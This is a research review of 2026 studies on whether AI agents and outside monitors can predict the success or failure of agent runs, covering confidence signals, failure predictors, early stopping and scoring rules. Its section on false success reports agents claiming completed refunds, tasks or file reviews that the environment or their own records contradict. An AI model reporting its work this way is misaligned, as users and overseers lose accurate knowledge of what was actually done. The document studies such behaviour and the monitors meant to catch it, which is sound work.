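Asking the model usually worked better. Bouchard and Chauhan showed each model its own run up to the final action, asked whether the run had succeeded, and measured the probability it gave to the answer "True". The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks, where the individual figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks. Running the agent three more times and checking whether it behaved the same way was often at least as informative, but requires finished runs.

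Developers with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict success from a coding model's activations at the points where it chooses its actions.

### A signal that arrives late

*Last Step Matters* follows these signals through long runs. The researchers tested five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp has questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run.

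Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. No signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point, which can be identified only after the run ends, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the AUROC at the halfway point only to 0.62.

The researchers attribute this to path switching, where the agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to name a person who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

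| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Rewords the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches again and combines the clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for a Nobel laureate among the school's former pupils | 90% |
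| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

Confidence fell for four steps while the agent was getting closer to the answer. The low numbers were reasonable judgements of the early searches, but the agent soon abandoned those searches. A monitor that stopped runs below 60% would have ended this one just before the agent found the right person.

Such switches are common. The researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of Humanity's Last Exam runs. The runs averaged 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches, respectively. These are undercounts, because the search found only about three quarters of the switches that people marked by hand in 200 runs.

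Confidence also became more informative after the last switch. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, one model's AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it, and it rose similarly on easy and hard questions. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, and finding good evidence both raises an agent's confidence and gives it a reason to stop switching.

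A coding agent changes files as it works, so its early decisions limit what it can do later. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents switched paths in only half of their runs, 2.1 times on average. Their confidence was also more informative midway, as measured by AUROC.

| Model and tasks | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
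| GLM-4.7, coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Even in research runs, the first half contains more information than the agent's confidence reflects. Another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

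### Reconsider midway or retry afterwards?

Low confidence halfway through a research run is a poor reason to interrupt it. If a monitor flagged every run with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% of the flagged runs would be failures, hardly more than the 62% among all runs. At the last step, the same threshold catches only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the runs it flags are failures.

The researchers therefore compared two ways of using confidence. In the first, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts at each step. If its confidence is too low, it reconsiders the action before taking it, with those doubts included in its prompt. The second method, BrowseConf-Neg, lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the agent is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts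 again, for up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, retrying gave more accurate answers with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

This result may not hold for other kinds of tasks. Research agents mostly read, so they can restart without undoing anything. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reconsidering midway raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% in the household simulation ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% in the online shop WebShop. But it often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. An agent that reconsiders until its confidence is high can therefore settle on a bad plan.

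### Estimates before, during and after coding

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested self-assessment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files. A separate copy of the agent's model made the assessments. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it read the run so far and considered whether the agent seemed confused and whether the agent had found the cause of the problem. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch and the changed code. It could not run the code or see any test results.

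The table shows the average estimated chance of success, in percent. The last column comes from a different prompt, which told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
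| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate after the work was 77%. The agents' estimates fell during the runs, but by similar amounts whether the agent was going to succeed or fail, so the fall doesn't show a growing awareness of trouble. Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Halfway through the run, its average estimate was only 10 points above the true success rate, but the model had not become better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail (its AUROC was 0.52).

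No stage gave a useful ranking, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.64 across all models, stages and prompts. For all three models, advance estimates ranked runs slightly better than ordinary reviews of the patch, but the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The advance estimate was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

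Asking reviewers to look for bugs helped in some cases. One patch that failed was supposed to add a new identifier to a library's search results. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. A reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

Prompting the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate, but it did not necessarily help them tell good patches from bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 points for bad ones, so the prompt only made it more pessimistic. Rescaling its ordinary estimates with a formula based on known outcomes corrected its overconfidence much better. Gemini and Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for bad patches (18 and 16 points) than for good ones (5 and 8), which suggests that they found real problems, but with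 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

### Why one study found a good signal and the other did not

At the end of a run, self-assessment had a mean AUROC of 0.85 in *Last Step Matters* and between 0.51 and 0.58 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 100 coding tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70.

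Separating ranking from calibration resolves part of the disagreement. The research agents were badly overconfident too. Even at the last step, their stated confidence was off by 34 points on average, and the coding reviewers' average estimates were 34 to 55 points too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same with three ways of asking for confidence. The numbers were useful for ranking but needed correcting before they could be read as probabilities.

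The difference in ranking probably has more to do with the evidence available. A research agent that has found the right person can check each clue against a web page, and one that has found nobody has a long record of failed searches. The reviewer of a finished patch had not seen the run that produced it and could not execute the code, so it had to judge by reading whether the patch would pass hidden tests. Agents on TerminalBench, which ran commands and assessed their own work, ended with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87, so coding itself is not the obstacle. But the tasks and models also differed, and neither study varied one factor at a time.

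A test on data analysis also suggests that the accuracy of an agent's estimates depends on the evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read an analysis and estimated how often repeating it with slightly different choices would lead to a more positive conclusion. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual results when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when there was no real effect.

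### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Both studies also calculate AUROC over a mixture of tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates recognising hard tasks from recognising a failing attempt. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, made several attempts at each ALFWorld task. Over the first three steps, its stated confidence ranked easy tasks above hard ones with an AUROC of 0.83. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61.

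Hathidara then trained the agent to give better estimates. The main part of the reward was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest estimate earns the most on average. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

Across four versions of the reward, the AUROC between tasks rose to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of the gains was statistically significant. The AUROC within tasks did not detectably change. Calibration improved greatly, but mostly because the agent learned that it usually fails. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, training helped the agent recognise failing attempts in the first few steps, but not over the whole run.

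### Claiming success after failing

At the end of a task, most users see a message from the agent rather than a probability. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. For example, an airline agent might confirm a $686 refund when the database contains no refund.

Advani studied 9,876 τ²-bench runs, 1,730 of which failed, by models from eight families. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failures. Over the whole benchmark, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action must have worked instead of checking.

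The other benchmark was AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. At the end, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani left out two agent designs that never record "fail", as well as runs that ended without a record. In 76% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent recorded "success". The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far behind current models, so this is not an estimate of how often today's agents wrongly record success.

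Agents may overestimate their success partly because of the feedback they receive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. A wrong field name produced an error message, but a decision that broke company policy usually did not, so the agent could see that its code had run but not that it had done the wrong thing.

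LLM judges were poor at spotting false success. Advani tested five judges, all older models, with five different prompts on about 200 τ²-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise that score. The judges put too much weight on confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated failed runs that ended with a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than those that ended with an admission. But hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the language is only part of the problem.

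On AppWorld, the judges' best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weak evidence against them. The judges rated whether the agent had completed the task, and the AUROC measured how well those ratings separated false successes from admitted failures. Since every run had failed, a perfect judge would have rated them all the same and scored 0.5.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs and learn from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. Their AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 on τ²-bench tasks not used in training. It fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, so each new kind of task needs its own labelled examples.

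Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of runs, a classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair because nearly half of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. By flagging 10% of its runs, the judge could have caught at most about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROCs are a better comparison because they do not depend on how common false success is.

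A more basic objection is that the labels and the classifier may be measuring the same thing. Advani labelled a failed τ²-bench run as a false success if its last message contained phrases such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". A classifier that reads the same message might simply learn those phrases. Advani made three checks:

- Removing the 30 most important trigger terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
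- Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone.
- On AppWorld, the labels came from the database and the classifier saw only the sequence of the agent's calls to the apps. It reached 0.95 on unseen tasks.

The first two checks make it unlikely that the classifier relies only on the labelling phrases. But the first check split the runs at random, so the same task could appear in both training and testing, and the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. The AppWorld check shows that false success is not an artefact of the phrases. It is weaker evidence that the classifier is useful, because the classifier had to separate false claims from admitted failures, which anyone can do by reading the status the agent recorded.

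False success was rare in the telecom part of τ²-bench, at 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer can check and change the phone's state, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on 15 cases in one domain. Transfers to a human also count as admitted failures, so the false success rate would be low in any domain where agents often hand over difficult cases.

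Newer agents still make false claims about their work, even when their own records contradict them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing collections of files. A program checked which files each agent opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

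To report accurately, these agents only had to compare the files they had been given with the files they had opened, not predict a hidden test result. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this. They deliberately made the file collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

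## How early can a failing run be recognised?

An agent's own confidence often becomes informative only near the end of a run. An outside model, called a failure predictor, can instead learn the signs of failure from many finished runs and then monitor new runs for them.

### Learning from finished runs

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses failure predictors to make benchmarks cheaper to run. Running a leading model once through the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified costs between $715 and $935, and developers repeat the test after every change to an agent. Much of that money is spent on steps that no longer affect the result. At step 23 of one run, the agent fixed a fault in how a library writes file paths, then went on testing until step 45. An evaluator who recognised the fix could have recorded a success at about half the cost.

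To train the predictor, Shi and colleagues collect finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. A run of T steps provides T + 1 prefixes as training examples, one from before the agent acts and one after each step. They label each prefix with the final outcome of its run and weight it by 1/(T + 1), so that a long run counts no more than a short one. A program then describes each prefix with three kinds of features.

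| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 115 | edits and tests so far, steps since the last error, repeated actions, whether fewer tests are failing |
| Text | 320 | word statistics from the task description, the agent's actions and the environment's replies |
| Reference solution | 82 | size of the correct patch, overlap between the files it changes and those the agent has touched |

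Only SWE-bench Verified supplies the reference solutions, and a monitor of real work would never have them. They turn out to matter little.

Two sets of decision trees read the features. One estimates the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. Shi and colleagues convert each raw score ŝ into a probability with a formula fitted on held-out runs:

p = σ(a · logit(ŝ) + b),

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) and σ is its inverse. The run stops as soon as either probability reaches its threshold. With both thresholds at 0.95, a run with a 0.80 chance of success and a 0.20 chance of failure continues. Shi and colleagues argue that success and failure show themselves in different ways, so each deserves its own model. But the two models have the same features and opposite labels, and the study does not compare them with a single model that has an upper and a lower threshold.

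The tests use agents that the predictor has not seen. TerminalBench appears twice below because its agents combine different models and harnesses, and Shi and colleagues ran one test with the agent's model excluded from the training data and another with its harness excluded. The last column shows how much early stopping changed an agent's measured success rate, on average.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Change in success rate |
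|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new harness | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictor stopped 35% of the runs and was right about 95% of them. The ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.991). Failure was easier to predict than success on the other two benchmarks, and on Toolathlon nearly all the savings came from predicted failures. Savings on SWE-bench Verified fell from 26.0% to 24.7% without the reference-solution features and to 16.4% without the behavioural features.

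These labels count every prefix of a failed run as a failure, even if the agent had not yet made a mistake. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, point out that the same opening steps may also occur in successful runs. They have a language model find the first critical error that the agent never corrects, and count only prefixes from that step onwards as failing. The model's choice was within one step of a human's in 80% of 150 runs. With the revised labels, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour and on repeated questions about its next move had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

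Outcome labels are suitable if the predictor should estimate a run's chance of success. If 60% of the runs with a certain opening succeed, a model trained on outcome labels learns to forecast 0.60 after that opening, which is correct. Pan and colleagues instead label whether the agent has already made the decisive error. Their AUROC pools runs from different tasks, and each agent attempted each task at most once, so it can't show whether the predictor recognises failing runs or merely hard tasks.

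### A predictor that never sees the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bugs from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself gives every attempt at the first bug a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs to compare.

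| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | 0 |
| Same bug as the successful run | Same bug as the failed run | 18 | 9 (ties) |

The AUROC over all 20 runs is 90/100, or 0.90. Within each bug it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score. The predictor can therefore identify the harder bug, but it can't tell which attempts at the same bug will fail.

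The pooled AUROC, computed over all tasks together, is a weighted average of two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross.

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model's attempts at the same task, A_within is the AUROC for those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.50 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.90 again.

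With more tasks, w shrinks towards zero. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured it in four public collections of repeated attempts.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Agents' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | three Llama-3 models |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B |

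LiveClawBench contains assistant tasks from ten domains, and the other three contain programming tasks. The largest value of w, the share of comparisons that are between attempts at the same task, was 0.00068 across the four. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect accuracy on these comparisons, and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.00034. The usual measure of accuracy therefore barely reflects the ability that a monitor needs, which is to tell apart attempts at the same task.

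To test how well a predictor can score using task difficulty alone, the researchers built a "difficulty oracle", which assigns each run the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC on SWE-agent was 0.945. Published AUROCs for predictors that read the runs are between 0.85 and 0.94. When runs are compared only within a task, the oracle scores exactly 0.500 because all attempts at a task share one failure rate.

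The oracle needs earlier attempts at the task. A predictor given only the text of the bug report and the name of the project had a pooled AUROC of about 0.6. On LiveClawBench, however, the task's domain and the difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's creators were enough for an AUROC of 0.826. Predictors given the runs themselves reached 0.73 to 0.75 on the same benchmark, but no more than 0.54 within tasks. The problem also occurs outside programming. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, an oracle based on other attempts had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and settings.

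### What the first turns reveal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained predictors on the beginnings of runs, using features similar to EarlyEval's, and tested them on new tasks. These are the results for SWE-agent.

| Turns seen | Runs that lasted this long | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
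| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After two turns, the predictor can hardly tell a failing attempt from a successful one. After 20 turns, it correctly orders about two in three pairs of failing and successful attempts. Short runs drop out of the later rows, but this does not explain the rise, because the within-task AUROC also rose among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, the AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

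Predictors from other groups did no better. When the researchers applied EarlyEval to SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when the within-task AUROC could only be 0.50. The within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps, and below 0.58 at the end of the run. EarlyEval is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular attempt is going wrong. This does not invalidate its savings, because someone scoring a benchmark benefits from a correct prediction whether it is based on the task or on the run.

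*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces each action to a type of activity and describes the run as a path through a small set of states, called an automaton. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the path. The reported AUROC is 0.941 for complete runs in the telecom part of τ²-bench and 0.799 for complete SWE-agent runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and obtained 0.806 on SWE-agent, so their version is probably faithful. After one turn, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507. Simple classifiers that read the agent's internal activations early in the run also averaged only about 0.51 within tasks.

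The strength of the agent may explain why SWE-agent and SWE-rebench differ. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66), with 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are imprecise because LiveClawBench has only about 1,000 pairs of attempts at the same task, roughly 59 per model. In the much larger SWE-agent collection, the AUROC after ten turns was also lower for the stronger model, at 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while strong agents may misread a requirement and then proceed competently. The study did not test this explanation.

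### Why "25% of the run" gives away the ending

Many studies test a predictor after a fixed fraction of the run. A live monitor cannot identify that point because the run's final length is not yet known. The number of turns up to that point also reveals the final length to the predictor. Suppose that successful runs usually take 20 turns, while failing agents continue until they reach the 80-turn limit. A quarter of the way through, a successful run will usually have 5 turns and a failing run will have 20, so the predictor can distinguish them just by counting turns.

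The difference between judging a run at a percentage of its length and judging it at a fixed turn is large enough to change conclusions. The rebuilt automaton had an AUROC of 0.630 at 25% of the run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as many turns to read. The final length of the run alone gave 0.614. Using a fixed number of tokens instead of turns also removed the advantage (0.571).

### When does stopping a run pay?

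Knowing which tasks are hard can still save a lot of computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to solve as many different tasks as possible. At each turn, a policy chooses an unsolved task, draws one of its recorded runs at random and deducts that run's tokens from the budget. With 2 million tokens, a policy that rotated through the tasks solved 53 of 500 using Qwen3.6-35B's runs. A policy that ordered the tasks by another model's success rate divided by token use solved 167. A policy with perfect knowledge of Qwen's own success rates would have solved 173.

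Using the automaton to stop runs early did not measurably increase the number of tasks solved. On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the researchers let the automaton decide after five turns whether to abandon a run. Only the tokens an abandoned run had already used counted against the budget. This policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks by estimated difficulty, depending on the budget, and it did not beat simple rotation. Adding the automaton to the difficulty-based policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which is within the margin of error.

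To find out how accurate a monitor must be, the researchers simulated monitors of known accuracy that also acted after five turns. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 this early. If the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 or more. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget is spent on easy tasks, where few runs fail.

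These thresholds apply when an evaluator can abandon one task and move on to another. For someone with a single important task, stopping is worthwhile only if a fresh attempt is better value than finishing the current one. The replay also treated the average cost of each task as known in advance, which favours choosing by difficulty.

### Comparing a run with other attempts at the same task

A far more favourable result comes from Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*. Their model, Precog-RM, has labelled attempts at the same task to compare each run with. A text encoder turns every action and every reply from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines these lists into a single point that represents the run. Precog-RM averages the points of the successful attempts to get a "success" prototype and does the same for the failed ones. A new run at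 distance d_s from the success prototype and d_f from the failure prototype has an estimated chance of success of

p = exp(−d_s) / [exp(−d_s) + exp(−d_f)].

For distances of 1 and 2, the estimate is 0.73. During training, the network repeatedly receives a few labelled attempts at one task and has to classify other attempts at the same task.

Gill and colleagues tested Precog-RM on tasks it had not trained on, drawn from τ²-bench, BFCL (multi-turn tool calls) and AgentClinic (interviewing and diagnosing a simulated patient). Three models acted as agents and attempted each task 50 times. The AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Gill and colleagues calculated it separately for each task and then averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't have inflated it.

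Two features of the test make it much easier than live monitoring. First, the best figure, 0.95 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on τ²-bench, comes from complete runs. Success on τ²-bench depends mainly on the final state of a database, which the agent's calls largely determine, so a complete run contains nearly all the evidence. Second, Precog-RM had about 33 labelled attempts at each task, which serve as a partial answer key. The averages over the three agents show that it needs far fewer, but it always needs at least one success and one failure.

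| Labelled attempts at the task | τ²-bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success and 1 failure | 0.871 | 0.840 | 0.713 |
| 2 of each | 0.903 | 0.856 | 0.763 |
| 4 of each | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| 8 of each | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.805 |

Most of the network's predictive performance comes from comparing a run with labelled attempts at the same task, rather than from training. With four labelled attempts of each kind, a network with random weights already had an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench, and training raised it to about 0.92. A network trained on BFCL scored only 0.76 on τ²-bench, which is worse than the untrained network. The predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained on early turns had no labelled attempts at the task they were judging, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

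Weak agents do not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the strongest of the three agents on τ²-bench, and its failing runs were the easiest to tell from its successful ones. GPT-5-mini was the weakest and had the lowest AUROC, 0.925. On the other two benchmarks, AUROC did not consistently rise or fall with agent strength.

Gill and colleagues trained a version of Precog-RM on prefixes of runs and let it stop a run once its confidence in either outcome reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of the τ²-bench runs and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of them, which saved 20% of all steps. On BFCL, it stopped 37% of runs, was correct for 90% of them and saved 16% of steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the steps saved, but accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on BFCL. These accuracies can't be compared directly with AUROC, because always predicting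 failure is right 90% of the time on a task that fails nine times in ten. Still, the outcome can be partly predicted before a run ends when labelled attempts are available.

On AgentClinic, the early predictions were close to chance, partly because the outcome may not have been determined yet. Gill and colleagues took finished interviews and had the agent make its final diagnosis ten more times for each. For the three agents in the main tests, 17% to 34% of the interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, so no monitor could have predicted with certainty how those runs would end. For the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, only 3% of interviews led to such a mixture.

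Gill and colleagues also used the early predictions to save computation in reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on retail tasks from τ²-bench with a method that makes 16 attempts at each task and rewards those that do better than the group's average. When Precog-RM's confidence was high enough, the system ended the attempt and used the predicted outcome as the reward. The labelled attempts came either from the training run itself or from a collection that another model had produced beforehand. In some versions, four of the 16 attempts always ran to the end. The table gives averages over three training runs.

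| Labelled attempts | Threshold | Attempts that always finish | Compute saved | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 16 | – | 35.0% |
| From the training run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| From the training run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| From the training run | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| From the training run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
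| Collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Full training raised the model's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. The version that saved 47.3% raised it to 31.9%, which is only 78% of that improvement. Gill and colleagues emphasise this version because its success rate is within one standard deviation of the rate from full training. Only the version that saved 10.1% showed no loss. The savings also leave out the resources used to produce the attempts collected beforehand.

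### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Stopping runs at a fixed probability requires both a good ranking and calibration, which AUROC does not measure. Precog-RM stopped τ²-bench runs only when it assigned an outcome a probability of at least 90%, but its predictions were correct for only 84% of the stopped runs.

The Brier score is the average of (F − Y)², where F is the forecast chance of success and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose five runs reach a promising state and four of them succeed, while five others reach a poor state and only one succeeds.

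| Forecast for promising runs | Forecast for poor runs | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The forecasts of 0.99 and 0.90 rank the runs as well as the accurate forecasts do, but their Brier score is worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.50. A monitor that requests help when a forecast falls below 0.5 would never request it based on these forecasts.

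As with Hathidara's training reward, which uses the same squared error, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p equals q.

A monitor makes a new forecast at every step, so Raghu and colleagues extend proper scoring to the whole sequence. With the Brier score, a run of T steps scores

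Σ_t w_t (F_t − Y)²,

where the weights w_t are positive, add up to 1 and do not depend on the forecasts. Their usual weights fall steadily from the first step to the last, because early errors can affect more of the run. For two steps the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Forecasts of 0.5 and then 0.7 for a successful run have squared errors of 0.25 and 0.09, and the score is 0.197. Each term is lowest on average when its forecast is honest, so honesty at every step is the best strategy for the whole sequence.

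A common shortcut is to combine the forecasts into one number before scoring them, but this can reward dishonesty. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at the first step and then moves to either 0.7 or 0.3. If it moves to 0.7, the average of the honest forecasts is 0.6, which is too low. A forecaster who exaggerates the second forecast to 0.9 raises the average to 0.7 and gets a better expected score. Scoring only the last forecast avoids this but ignores the early forecasts, which are the ones a monitor would act on.

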